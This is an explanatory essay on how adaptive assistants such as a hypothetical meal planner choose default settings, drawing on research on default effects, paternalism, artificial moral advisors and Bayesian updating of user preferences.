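# Default settings in adaptive assistants and how far user input should govern them

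## Adaptive assistants, their default settings and two questions about authority

An adaptive assistant is software that advises a person or acts for them and changes its behaviour in response to that person. Navigation systems, film recommenders, spelling correctors and chatbots all fit this description to some degree. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher defines a personal AI assistant as any program that can take a target, such as finding the best restaurant nearby, and pick the option that does best on some metric. His examples are mostly domestic and include choosing a film or a meal to cook, planning a trip and filing taxes.

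Part of the metric comes from the user, and the rest comes from the designer, meaning the company or team that builds the assistant. Much of the designer's part consists of default settings. A default setting is what the assistant does when the user has not said or shown what they want.

One example is a meal-planning assistant that picks seven dinners a week and draws up the shopping list. Its designer has stocked it with popular recipes, most of which contain meat, so its default setting is to suggest mostly meat dishes. The user may be happy with meat, may be a vegetarian, or may have vaguely meant to eat less of it for years, and on the first evening the assistant has no data to distinguish these cases.

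An adaptive assistant can learn what a user wants from explicit or implicit input. Explicit input is what the user states, such as an instruction ("no meat"), a correction or a changed setting. Implicit input is what the assistant infers from the user's behaviour, history or context, such as three weeks of swapping out every chicken dish. In *Adaptive and Adaptable Systems*, Fischer (2023) makes a similar distinction between what users tell a system through questionnaires and preference settings and what the system infers from usage data.

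Systems also differ in who makes the change. Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, call a system adaptable if the user can change its settings by hand, and adaptive if it changes itself based on its assumptions about what the user needs. They put the two at opposite ends of a scale, with three positions in between. For the meal planner, the scale would run roughly as follows. At the adaptive end, the planner removes fish from the menu without telling the user, after the user has skipped it a few times. At the next position, it announces the change before making it. In the middle, it offers some changes, such as fewer fish dishes or smaller portions, and the user picks. At the fourth position, the user asks for a menu without fish and the planner makes the change. At the adaptable end, the user deletes the fish dishes from the recipe list by hand.

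Many products combine adaptive and adaptable features. Fischer's example is AutoCorrect, the spelling feature in Microsoft Word. It automatically corrected "hte" to "the", but it also changed "EHR" to "HER" in a letter to the Education and Human Resources division of an American science funder, and the writer didn't notice. Users can adapt the feature by entering an exception by hand, after which AutoCorrect leaves the abbreviation alone.

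Fischer also describes a rental car whose navigation system advised him to leave the freeway at every exit. He couldn't find out why, and switched it off. The rental agent later explained that the previous renter had selected an option, deep in the menus, to avoid freeways. One driver's explicit input had in effect become the next driver's default, although no designer had chosen it. Oppermann and colleagues describe the same hazard on shared computers in teaching laboratories. Without a saved profile for each student, the software either starts every session from its default features or carries over whatever it inferred about the previous student.

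### The artificial moral advisor

The rental car went wrong because the settings were not the driver's own. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that would instead give moral advice based largely on the user's own standards. The paper starts from the premise that people often fall short of standards they sincerely hold. Someone who cares about the environment may not know what their empty cup is made of, or whether the contents of a particular bin ever reach a recycling plant. Someone who cares about animals may buy eggs because of the picture on the box. These people have the values but lack information and the time to process it.

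The artificial moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose would take its moral criteria, such as values, goals or principles, from the user. The software would gather facts from its surroundings, model them according to those criteria, work out which option meets the criteria best, and recommend it to the user, who would remain free to ignore the advice. They point out that a restaurant app already does nearly all of this when it maps cheap places nearby. If the user asked for places that serve no meat from intensive farming instead of cheap ones, the app would perform the same operations, but one of the criteria would be moral. Giubilini and Savulescu add that the advisor might also rank the options by how closely each complies with the user's standards.

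Applying these steps to the meal planner reveals a difficulty that the ranking hides. Suppose the user says they care about both animal welfare and a quick dinner. The planner looks up ingredients, farming methods and cooking times, and scores three dishes from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The scores in this example are invented.

| Dish | Animal welfare | Speed | Total if welfare counts 0.7 and speed 0.3 | Total if welfare counts 0.3 and speed 0.7 |
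|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil stew | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Free-range omelette | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Chicken curry | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

The stew ranks first by a wide margin under the first set of weights and last, just behind the chicken, under the second. The user has truthfully stated both criteria, but the order of the list still depends on two numbers that most people would never think to mention. Giubilini and Savulescu allow for weights, though someone still has to set them: a strict utilitarian's advisor would consider only expected utility (roughly, how much good each option would probably do), while other people's advisors would balance it against, say, religious criteria.

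The advisor draws on an older idea in moral philosophy, the "ideal observer". According to the philosopher Jason Kawall, Roderick Firth's 1952 article is perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the idea, though readers have found versions of it in David Hume and Adam Smith. On Firth's account, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can keep them all in mind at once. It has no stake in the outcome, is free of passions and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. A common objection is that no such person exists, which Giubilini and Savulescu treat as a reason to see how closely software could approximate one.

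Their advisor keeps some of these traits with little change. It has no emotions, although it may advise the user on which emotions fit a situation. It is consistent, giving the same advice whenever the criteria, the relevant facts and the kind of request are the same. It favours nobody unless the user instructs it to. The user, rather than the advisor, is the normal human being.

The advisor's main departure from Firth's observer concerns omniscience. Firth had his observer know all the non-ethical facts, not only the morally relevant ones, because a test of moral relevance would have presupposed the definition of morality he was trying to supply. A working program can't gather every fact, so it needs some test of relevance, and Giubilini and Savulescu take that test from the user. As a result, the advisor's output is always conditional on the user's principles, whereas Firth's observer is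 absolute, with reactions that don't depend on anyone's point of view. Two people with different principles can ask the advisor the same question and get opposite answers, and neither counts as a mistake by the advisor's standards.

That arrangement assumes that users can state their principles. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that many can't; few people think of themselves as utilitarians or Kantians, and some don't know the terms. The advisor would ask these users what they consider appropriate in various circumstances, store the answers, and work out a set of rules to use from then on. Before recommending a restaurant, for example, it might list possible concerns, such as animal welfare or fair trade, and remember which one the user picked. Alternatively, a Catholic expert could enter ready-made criteria for people who want to live as good Catholics but are unsure what the doctrine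 requires day to day, and a utilitarian philosopher could do the same for utilitarians.

Researchers already collect values in a similar way. In the user study for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), all 121 participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire that profiled their values. The researchers then generated four AI replies to each of a set of everyday dilemmas, one for each combination of the two possible decisions and the two values in tension. This let them separate advice that matched a person's values in its recommendation from advice that matched them in its reasoning. The distinction matters for a meal planner. If a user wants lentils for the animals' sake but the planner recommends them because they are cheap, it will recommend chicken instead when chicken goes on sale.

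Asking users about their values has limits, though. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes an imaginary woman, Flora, who can't decide what to order at lunch after listening to her friends argue about diet and climate. Part of her trouble is that she doesn't know whether fish feel pain or how the chickens lived, and an advisor could help a good deal with that. But the conversation has also shaken some of her values, including her assumption that ecosystems matter only for their usefulness. A questionnaire would record her answer on that point, but she might have made it up on the spot.

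Giubilini and Savulescu later made a related criticism of their own design in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), written with three co-authors. They object that the earlier kind of advisor works from static inputs, even if the user can update them, while people's values change with experience and often go unstated. Their proposed replacement, iSAGE, would be a language model trained further on one person's writings, questionnaire answers and records of behaviour, from which it would infer what that person values and how this has changed. This moves their design from explicit towards implicit input. iSAGE remains hypothetical, and they say that nobody has tested language models in this role.

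### What governs the assistant when the user is silent

Neither version of the advisor settles what should happen before the user has given it any input. In the 2017 examples, the user has always just told the software that they care about recycling and now wants to know about the bin. The meal planner may have to recommend a dinner before its user has told it what they care about, and that dinner will contain meat unless the designer has decided otherwise.

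A user's first instruction still leaves many choices open. A user who types "vegetarian" has ruled out chicken but has said nothing about eggs from caged hens, cheese made with animal rennet, wine in the sauce, salt, price or portion size. The planner could ask about each of these, but a user who wants dinner won't answer forty questions, and someone still has to choose the questions. The advisor's list of ethical concerns has the same problem. Users can tick animal welfare or fair trade if those are listed, but a concern about the water needed to grow almonds may never come up.

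One could fill the gaps using other people's choices. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest linking the advisor to users with similar values and learning from what they choose. This would probably work better than guessing, but wherever the user has been silent, the advice would follow somebody else's values, and the user may not realise it.

O'Neill and colleagues go further and argue that full personalisation is out of reach in practice. Even if the system takes in the user's moral views and adapts to them over time, its initial design "comes from elsewhere", unless the user builds the whole thing from scratch. They mean the designer's choices, the institution behind the designer, and the standards bodies and commercial pressures behind both. Even layout has an influence, because the planner has to put one dish at the top of the list and the order of the options affects what people choose. O'Neill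 and colleagues doubt that a user could ever adequately confirm that such a system was serving the user's values and not someone else's. That may be too pessimistic for a meal planner, where a vegetarian can at least see whether a dish contains meat. It is more persuasive for settings that the user can't detect from the meal, such as the weights in the table above.

So the first question is what should govern an assistant before its user has spoken, and on the matters the user never mentions.

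### Whether the user's criteria should always prevail

The second question arises once the user has spoken clearly. An advisor that takes its criteria from the user works as well for a psychopath as for a saint, which Giubilini and Savulescu see as a serious objection. They propose that moral experts build in some basic "moral filters", which would keep the software from, for example, advising anyone to kill or steal. The meal planner's meat recipes are a default and give way as soon as the user objects, whereas a filter is a hard rule that no user can change. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that a filter will sometimes give the wrong result, since stealing is permissible in rare cases, perhaps to save someone from starvation. They think this is tolerable as long as users know that the advisor cannot help them in such cases.

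Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the advisor will influence the user's criteria. A user who asks for strictly utilitarian advice may learn that they ought to give away half their income. They might then settle on a third, or decide that they were never really a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu welcome either outcome as progress towards a better fit between principles and judgements, and they would like the advisor's role to extend, in the end, to "perhaps even persuader". O'Neill and colleagues usefully distinguish between helping users act on the values they hold and making their decisions morally better. These functions coincide only for people whose values are already roughly sound.

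Filters against killing and theft protect other people, so they don't help with most requests to a meal planner, which mainly affect the person who will eat the meal. Suppose a user who has mentioned a diagnosis of high blood pressure asks for a week of salty noodle soups, and the assistant estimates that a different plan would serve the user better. Following the instruction anyway is deference, while overriding it or steering the user away from it for their own good is paternalism.

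Two claims support deference to users. The first, often associated with the philosopher John Stuart Mill, is the factual claim that a person knows better than anyone else what is good for them. If this best-judge claim is true, an assistant that departs from its user's instructions will usually serve that user worse.

The right-to-decide claim is the moral claim that people are entitled to settle their own affairs even when they judge them badly. Proof that the user is wrong about the soup would count against the best-judge claim but not against the right-to-decide claim.

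## How designers choose a default and why most users keep it

Evidence from insurance, pensions and older software suggests that many people never change default settings, so an assistant's defaults are likely to matter. *Smart Defaults* (Smith, Goldstein and Johnson, 2009) describes what happened when New Jersey and Pennsylvania made drivers choose between a cheap car insurance policy and an expensive one that included the right to sue. New Jersey made the cheap policy the default, and 21% of its drivers bought the right to sue. In Pennsylvania, where the expensive policy was the default, 70% ended up with it.

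Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 49 percentage points. A pension plan at a single company allows a cleaner comparison.

### One company's pension plan

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k) plan, a type of workplace pension. Before April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone the plan's record keeper, and choose what share of their pay to save and which funds to put it in. From 1 April, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay in a money market fund, a cautious investment with low returns. They could change the rate or the fund at any time.

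On the same day, the company abolished its one-year waiting period for joining, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have mixed up the effects of the two changes. To avoid this, Madrian and Shea singled out the people hired in the year before the switch. These employees could also join from 1 April, with the same choice of funds, but they still had to sign up.

According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees. *For Better or For Worse*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, found that participation under automatic enrolment was above 85% at all three large firms examined.

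Many of the new savers kept both the default 3% rate and the default money market fund, a combination that very few employees had picked when they had to choose for themselves. Even if the new savers had wanted to save all along and the paperwork had put them off, that wouldn't explain why they kept this combination. Staying at 3% could also cost them money. After a year of service, the company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of pay. An employee who saved 3% therefore received an extra 1.5% of pay from the company, and could have received 3% by saving 6%.

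Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea on a simulation from an earlier version of their paper. The simulation indicated that, because people stick to the default, total savings in the plan might after only a few years be lower than in a plan that made everyone decide. The default helped people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it probably also reduced saving by some who would have signed up anyway and picked a higher rate.

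### Implied endorsement, cognitive biases and effort

Smith and colleagues identify three causes of default effects, which they call "implied endorsement, cognitive biases, and effort".

Implied endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation, or as a sign of what most others choose. Madrian and Shea thought that many employees had read the 3% rate as investment advice from the company. A user of the meal planner might also assume that a nutritionist chose the portion sizes, when a programmer had copied them from a recipe site. Relying on a default in this way can be reasonable, since the designer often knows more than the user. It also depends on trust. Smith and colleagues cite research suggesting that shoppers who distrust a seller may reject its default as an attempt to manipulate them.

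The cognitive bias that Smith and colleagues discuss most is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. People may feel that they already own the default option and would lose something by switching. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2012) describes asking about 150 law students to imagine taking a job at a salary of $120,000. Half were told that the law gave them two weeks' holiday, and they named the most they would pay for two more. The others were told that they had a legal right to the two extra weeks, and they named the least they would accept to waive it. The median answer was $6,000 in the first group and $13,000 in the second. Some of the gap may reflect implied endorsement, because students could infer from a law granting four weeks that four weeks is normal.

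Effort covers the work of finding, understanding and changing a setting. Sunstein adds procrastination, since people who mean to change a setting may put it off for years. But effort can't fully explain why people keep defaults. Smith and colleagues report an online experiment on organ donation in which keeping the default and changing it took the same number of clicks, yet 42% of people became donors when they had to opt in and 82% did when they had to opt out. Equal clicks don't quite mean equal effort, though, because accepting the default lets people avoid thinking about their own death, which a considered choice requires.

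A designer who wants users to choose more freely needs to know why they keep the default. If changing it takes too much effort, moving a buried setting to the front screen should help. If users mistake the default for advice, the designer could add a notice that it isn't a recommendation. Smith and colleagues suggest wording for such a notice, but they expect warnings to be less effective against a cognitive bias.

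Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing Is a Form of Paternalism*, cites a study of end-of-life care in which researchers told people that there was a default and that it had been chosen because defaults affect decisions. Telling them made essentially no difference to what they chose. Sunstein takes this as a sign that people are comfortable with defaults, but a bias that a warning can't remove would explain the result equally well.

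### The size and reliability of the effect

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Every study compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people either accepted or declined something, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

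Results varied widely around this average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, which fits two of the causes Smith and colleagues describe.

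Publication bias could have inflated the average, since journals tend to prefer striking results and researchers may not publish failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for the lopsided pattern of results that this bias usually produces. One method suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and adding them raised the estimate to 0.80. A second test found no significant lopsidedness. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution, because such tests can be misleading when results vary this much.

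Research on nudges in general seems to call for caution. Nudges change how a choice is presented while leaving every option open. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined results from more than 200 publications on nudges, including defaults, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data that year, corrected for publication bias, and found an average effect close to zero, 0.04. They noted that the effects varied enough that some nudges may still work.

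Defaults are probably among the nudges that work. Madrian and Shea used personnel records from a company that had changed its pension plan for its own reasons, rather than a small experiment that might have gone unpublished had it failed. Default effects therefore seem real, but the figure of 0.68 is less certain and should not be applied to a meal planner.

Some defaults lose most of their users. Sunstein describes a British savings plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12% of pay. After a year, only about a quarter of employees were still at that rate, and about 60% had moved to a lower one. Low earners were more likely to stay, perhaps because they had more pressing worries or less confidence in their own judgement. Sunstein also notes that about 80% of American women change their surname when they marry, although the legal default is to keep it. They know what they want,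 the wedding gives them an obvious moment to act, and for some the change is part of the celebration.

In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White and colleagues combined four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, with four pilots. Defaults had an advantage when people decided quickly, but a trivial one or none when they took longer. Someone choosing dinner on a phone in a supermarket queue is probably deciding quickly.

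### What a designer can infer from an unchanged setting

It is risky to assume that users who leave a setting unchanged are satisfied with it, though designers are often tempted to do so. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and one setting with two positions, A and B. For the meal planner, A might be menus with meat and B menus without. Seven hundred users prefer A and 300 prefer B. Of the users who start with the wrong setting, 40% eventually switch, and the rest never get round to it or never notice that they can.

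Suppose 700 of 1,000 users prefer setting A, 300 prefer B, and 40% of those who don't get their preferred setting by default switch to it. If A is the default, 120 users switch to B. The designer sees that 88% of users kept A, but about one in five of those 880 would rather have B. If B is the default, 280 users switch to A. The designer sees that 72% kept B, which makes it look popular, although 420 of those 720 users would rather have A.

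The designer can use the same numbers to estimate what one person prefers. A designer who knows that 70% of users prefer A would start with a 70% chance that any newcomer does too. If the newcomer then leaves default A alone, that estimate should rise to only about 80%. A user who opens the menu and switches to B gives much better evidence, since in this simple case nobody switches by mistake.

Sunstein suggests comparing how many people opt out under different defaults. If 2% leave one default and 50% leave another, the first is probably better. Here, 12% of users leave A and 28% leave B, so the comparison favors A. But the comparison assumes that switching is equally easy in both directions. If the designer puts the switch from A to B on the front screen and hides the switch from B to A five menus down, B will seem better than it is.

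### Mass default, active choice and personalised default

Designers don't always give a default much thought. Smith and colleagues describe a large manufacturer whose ordering website accidentally preselected the cheapest option for every feature. Customers who chose without a default systematically picked more expensive options, so the mistake cost the company revenue and left buyers with products that suited them less well.

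Smith and colleagues suggest setting the default to whatever most people would pick if they had to choose without one. Sunstein suggests what most people would choose if they were adequately informed. Both rules need evidence about preferences, and the evidence can conflict. Most Americans approve of organ donation in opinion polls, but only a minority agree to become donors when a vehicle registration office requires them to answer. Similarly, users of a meal planner might say in a survey that they want to eat less meat but keep choosing meat dishes.

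Any mass default will also be wrong for some people. Smith and colleagues give the example of airbags, which saved lives overall but endangered children and small women when every car had the same kind. Many newer systems sense the weight of the person in the seat and switch the airbag on or off accordingly. Smith and colleagues call this a "smart default", one that a company sets using what it knows about the customer. A smart default for a pension might depend on age, family status and planned retirement date.

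Smith and colleagues also propose "adaptive defaults", which use each choice in a series to set the default for the next. When a car buyer picks a powerful engine, the website preselects sports wheels and performance tyres, which the buyer can still change. A meal planner uses a smart default if it starts a user in India with more vegetarian dishes than a user in Argentina, and an adaptive default if it adds more lentils on Wednesday because the user picked them on Monday and Tuesday. Both are personalised defaults, set for each user from information about that user. They leave open whether the company is to blame for a poor algorithm or the customer for accepting the default when it is wrong.

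The main alternative to a default is active choice, in which the user must choose before going on. To decide among a mass default, active choice and a personalised default, Sunstein compares two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time, effort and worry of choosing, plus the designer's cost of explaining the options or collecting data. Error costs arise when people end up with a setting that doesn't suit them.

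A mass default works well when the subject is confusing, people would rather not choose and their needs are similar. Active choice works better when people know the subject, want to choose and have different needs, or when the designer is ignorant or untrustworthy. Sunstein is most hopeful about personalised defaults, provided they are accurate, the designer is trustworthy and users can opt out.

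To illustrate the test with the 1,000 users, suppose that a user loses 2 units of welfare by deciding on a setting and 10 by living with the wrong one. Active choice leaves 5% of users with the wrong setting, because some people misread the question or guess. Personalisation involves a loss of 1 unit per user and gives 90% of them the right setting. As before, 40% of users with the wrong setting switch, and each loses 2 units by deciding.

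| Arrangement | Cost of deciding and personalising | Users left with the wrong setting | Total if a wrong setting costs 10 | Total if a wrong setting costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass default A | 240 | 180 | 2,040 | 3,840 |
| Active choice | 2,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Personalised default | 1,080 | 60 | 1,680 | 2,280 |

When a wrong setting does 10 units of harm, a mass default is better than active choice, because asking everyone is a greater burden than the errors it prevents. Active choice is better at 20 units, and the two are equal at about 13.5. A designer might therefore reasonably use a mass default for the colour of the menu and ask every user about nut allergies.

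The personalised default has the lowest cost in both columns, but that result depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of 90%. If each error costs 10, personalisation costs more than the mass default once accuracy falls below about 85%. It also costs more if a wrong setting costs less than 7, because collecting the data then costs more than it saves.

Accuracy is hardest to achieve at the start. In Sunstein's example, someone setting up a new computer may have no record of past choices, so a personalised privacy setting is unlikely to be feasible. The meal planner may also lack such a record on its first evening. Some people will also object to a company keeping the record that personalisation needs, a drawback the table leaves out. Sunstein counts learning about the subject as an advantage of active choice, and users who never choose miss that learning.

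The table also weights every wrong setting equally. Sunstein warns against this, using a case in which 55% of people slightly prefer one option and 45% strongly prefer the other. He would probably side with the 45%. Meat and vegetarian menus may be like this. Suppose a meat eater who gets vegetarian menus loses 4 units and a vegetarian who gets meat menus loses 20. The total loss is then 3,840 under the meat default and 2,240 under the vegetarian default, although 70% of users prefer meat. Fewer meat eaters might switch over such a small loss, but even if none did, the total under the vegetarian default would be 2,800. A designer who considers only what the majority prefers can therefore choose the default with the greater total loss.

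### When asking is an imposition

Sunstein argues in his 2014 paper that active choice can be paternalistic, though it may look respectful because the designer doesn't steer anyone. Some people would rather not choose, because they are busy, know little about the subject, fear regret or don't enjoy choosing. A designer who makes them choose anyway, in the belief that choosing is good for them, is overriding that preference. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism".

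Whether requiring a choice is paternalistic depends on the designer's motive. A government that makes drivers state whether they will donate their organs is trying to save other people, so the requirement isn't paternalistic. A meal planner that won't show a recipe until the user has answered forty questions about nutrition, because its designer believes people should think harder about food, is paternalistic in the way Sunstein describes. If it asks about nut allergies because the designer can't safely guess the answer, the motive is mostly to get missing information, and few users would resent one question.

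Designers who force users to choose still need a default for when a user closes the window without answering. For most purchases, the default is that the customer gets nothing, and a meal planner could likewise plan no dinner.

Sunstein's preferred compromise is "simplified active choosing", in which users may either choose for themselves or take the default. In the invented case, its value depends on which users choose for themselves. Suppose reading the question imposes a burden of 0.5 on each user and a wrong setting imposes a burden of 10. If half of those who prefer A and half of those who prefer B choose for themselves, the total burden is 2,770, which is worse than all three arrangements in the table. If 240 of the 300 who prefer B do so and only 60 of those who prefer A, the total drops to 1,658, slightly below the personalised default. The compromise therefore works best when people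 with unusual needs know that their needs are unusual, as vegetarians generally do. Sunstein concedes that even this question will annoy people who didn't want to answer any.

### Whether a default can be neutral

O'Neill and colleagues give reasons to doubt that any default is neutral, even when the designer wants to avoid influencing users. They point out that every design has some influence, and that users can pick only among the assistants somebody has chosen to build. They also worry that an assistant could change its users' values without anyone intending it, or keep those values from changing as much as they otherwise would. For example, a user who sees chicken at the top of the list every night for five years may never have the doubts about chicken that a different list would have prompted.

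The obvious ways to choose a neutral default all have drawbacks. The planner could choose at random, giving half its users meat menus and the other half vegetarian ones. This treats the two options alike, but it gives 500 people the wrong setting and costs 3,400 in the original example, compared with 2,040 if every user starts with the majority's choice.

Setting the default to what most people choose is easier, but it also involves value judgements. Sunstein gives the example of marital surnames. A default based on what most Americans choose would change the wife's name and keep the husband's, and he thinks courts would almost certainly strike it down as discriminatory.

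The designer could ask users to choose instead of setting a default, but the wording of a question can influence people too. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people had to say whether they would get a flu shot. More said yes when the "no" option also mentioned a higher risk of flu and the loss of a $50 saving than when both options were worded plainly. Plain wording is clearly better for avoiding steering people, but the designer still chooses the questions.

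O'Neill and colleagues are therefore right that designers can't avoid having some influence. But defaults can still differ in how biased they are and how hard they are to justify, and the dispute over meat in chatbot recipes shows why this matters. Critics complain that chatbots asked for a quick dinner idea usually suggest meat or fish. They argue that companies that leave this pattern alone are already favouring convenience and their own income over animals and the climate. Since no default is neutral, they say, designers should make plant-based dishes the default, explain why, and let users opt out easily.

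The premise about neutrality doesn't justify that conclusion, because it would support a default of steak just as well. The ordinary justification for suggesting what most users want to eat is that fewer people end up with a dinner they don't want. To defeat it, the critics need to show that something else matters more than sparing people an unwanted dinner.

Harm to animals and the climate could justify a plant-based default. Sunstein holds that designers should prefer a default that avoids significant harm to third parties over one that causes it. Where people dispute how large the harm is, he thinks a default may be better than a mandate. His examples are organ donation and green energy, but the reasoning also applies to meat for anyone who counts animals as third parties. People on both sides of the dispute sometimes call the plant-based default paternalistic. The word doesn't fit if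 the aim is to spare chickens, although users may dislike being steered for the chickens' sake at least as much as for their own.

It is unclear whether a plant-based default would change many dinners. Sunstein reports that well over 90% of customers used green energy in two German communities that enrolled them automatically, compared with about 1% in other German towns. But green electricity works the same as any other in the home, while people usually have firm preferences about dinner, which make them less likely to keep a default. Many meat eaters would probably change the setting on the first evening, and others might move to a different assistant.

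### Defaults that serve the designer's revenue

Defaults can also be worth a lot of money to the designer. Smith and colleagues mention the argument that AOL paid four billion dollars for Netscape, an early web browser company, less for its software than for its home page, which about 40% of Netscape users had kept as their default. People may also use a browser's default search engine for years, and search companies earn billions from the advertisements beside their results. Sunstein's examples include "negative option marketing", in which a customer accepts something free and the seller enrols them in a plan with a monthly fee. He once accepted a free three-month magazine subscription and many years later was still paying for magazines he disliked.

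Companies now use similar methods to promote AI features. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) spent four months collecting 90 examples from 53 applications that had originally worked without generative AI. They found that Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the conversation list and didn't let users remove it. WhatsApp's search bar, which people had used to find contacts and messages, now also led to Meta's assistant.

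Settings that let users refuse something were much harder to find. On X, users needed five steps to stop the company from training AI on their data. Beignon and colleagues gathered their examples from their own applications, acquaintances and social media, so the collection can't show how common these designs are. They also don't claim that the designers meant harm. But the examples do show that companies can make a feature very easy to reach when they want people to use it.

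In the example of 1,000 users, a small payment is enough to change which default the designer prefers. Suppose that the company earns 3 units from each user on setting B, perhaps because a food manufacturer sponsors those menus, and that no users leave. With A as the default, 120 users switch to B and the company earns 360. With B as the default, 720 users are on it and the company earns 2,160. The change raises users' costs from wrong settings and switching by 2,720, about 900 more than the company gains. If the company then hides the setting so that only 10% of users with the wrong setting switch, its income rises to 2,790 and the users' costs rise from 4,760 to 6,440.

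Users sometimes do object to a default. In late 2007 Facebook began telling members' friends, by default, what the members had bought on other websites. Tens of thousands joined a petition group within a week, and Facebook made the feature opt-in. Sunstein expects competition to restrain the worst defaults in this way, but less so when the terms are in small print. Facebook's members found out because their friends could see their purchases, whereas a user of the meal planner would have no similar sign that a sponsor had moved a brand of stock cube up the list.

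Regulators can require a default that protects users, but a company with regular access to its customers can often persuade them to give it up. In 2010 the US Federal Reserve barred banks from charging overdraft fees on ATM and debit card payments unless the customer had explicitly agreed to them. Banks wanted the fees, so they advertised overdraft coverage heavily and let customers agree by pressing a button at an ATM, and large numbers did. One bank's marketing material, which Sunstein reproduces, told customers that "yes" would keep their account working the same and "no" would change it.

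## How an assistant learns from its user and why it can stay close to its default

An adaptive assistant can start from its designer's default and move away from it as evidence about the user comes in. It starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the user's possible preferences before any input from that user. It then works in a loop, acting on those probabilities, updating them when the user responds, and using the new ones to choose its next action.

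On Monday, for example, the meal planner might put a 90% probability on the user wanting meat, so it suggests chicken curry. The user swaps the curry for lentil stew. The planner lowers the probability a little and uses the new estimate to pick Tuesday's dinner. Explicit input, such as typing "no meat", should change the probability much more than a single swap.

An assistant that suggests dinners can get feedback from its user every evening for months and still offer roughly the menu it began with. Its prior may be too strong, or the designer may have left the user's preference out of the prior altogether. The assistant may never offer a dish the user would have liked. If it is a language model, its training may also have kept it close to an earlier version of itself.

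### How strong the prior is

The planner needs to estimate the share of evenings on which this user wants meat. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient prior for a share. Its two numbers work like counts of imaginary past evenings, a with meat and b without, and the planner's estimate is the mean, a/(a + b). Each real request for meat adds 1 to a, and each request for a meatless meal adds 1 to b.

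Suppose the designer chooses Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 18/20, or 0.9. After n meatless requests in a row, the mean is 18/(20 + n), which reaches one half at the sixteenth request and falls below it at the seventeenth. For more than two weeks, the planner would assign a probability of at least one half to a meat request from someone who had never made one. With Beta(1.8, 0.2), which also has a mean of 0.9, the first meatless request lowers the mean to 0.6 and the second lowers it to 0.45.

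Both planners would suggest the same first dinner by default, but they make different assumptions about people. Under Beta(18, 2), only about one user in 26,000 wants meat on fewer than half of all evenings, which is implausibly few in any country with vegetarians. Under Beta(1.8, 0.2), about one in 19 does.

A designer with records from existing users can therefore check the strength of the prior as well as its mean. A weak prior isn't always better. If a meat eater has a vegetarian friend to stay for two nights, a planner with a weak prior will predict meatless dinners even after the friend has gone home. If users differ very little, two unusual dinners are probably due to chance, and the planner should give them little weight.

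The assistant takes longest to adapt to people with mixed tastes. Under a Beta(18, 2) prior, the mean probability that a user wants meat drops below one half only when meatless requests outnumber meat requests by at least 17. Someone who wants a meatless dinner on two evenings out of three reaches that point after about seven weeks.

The counting rule can also mishandle explicit input. "No meat" is an instruction about every future dinner. If the planner records it as one more meatless evening, the mean falls from 0.9 to about 0.86, and the user gets chicken again the next day. The fix is to treat an instruction as much stronger evidence than a single choice, because a weaker prior would only hide the mistake.

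### Preferences the designer left out

The planner can update its probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each possible preference by the probability that a user with that preference would have responded as this user did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a preference's old probability is zero, its new one is zero too, whatever the user does.

Suppose the designer allowed for two kinds of user, 70% meat eaters and 30% vegetarians, and assumed that a meat eater turns down any given meat dish 20% of the time and a vegetarian 95% of the time. The actual user eats meat but can't stand onions, and she turns down two meat dishes in a row because both contain them. The planner computes 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.028 for "meat eater" and 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.271 for "vegetarian". After rescaling, it gives a 91% probability to her being a vegetarian, so it suggests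 a lentil stew, which also contains onions.

Her responses changed the planner's behaviour only by moving it between two wrong answers, and it ended up more confident than it began. A designer can reduce this risk by reserving some probability for "none of the above", watching for users whose responses fit none of the listed types, and letting users say what they want in their own words.

A language model has an advantage here because it can act on "no onions" even if nobody thought to list onions as a preference. It may still do badly for people unlike those who supplied its training data. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that companies train models on judgements from a few thousand people and then deploy them to billions, many of whose preferences never appeared in training. The model probably won't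 give those preferences a starting probability of exactly zero, but the probability may be very low.

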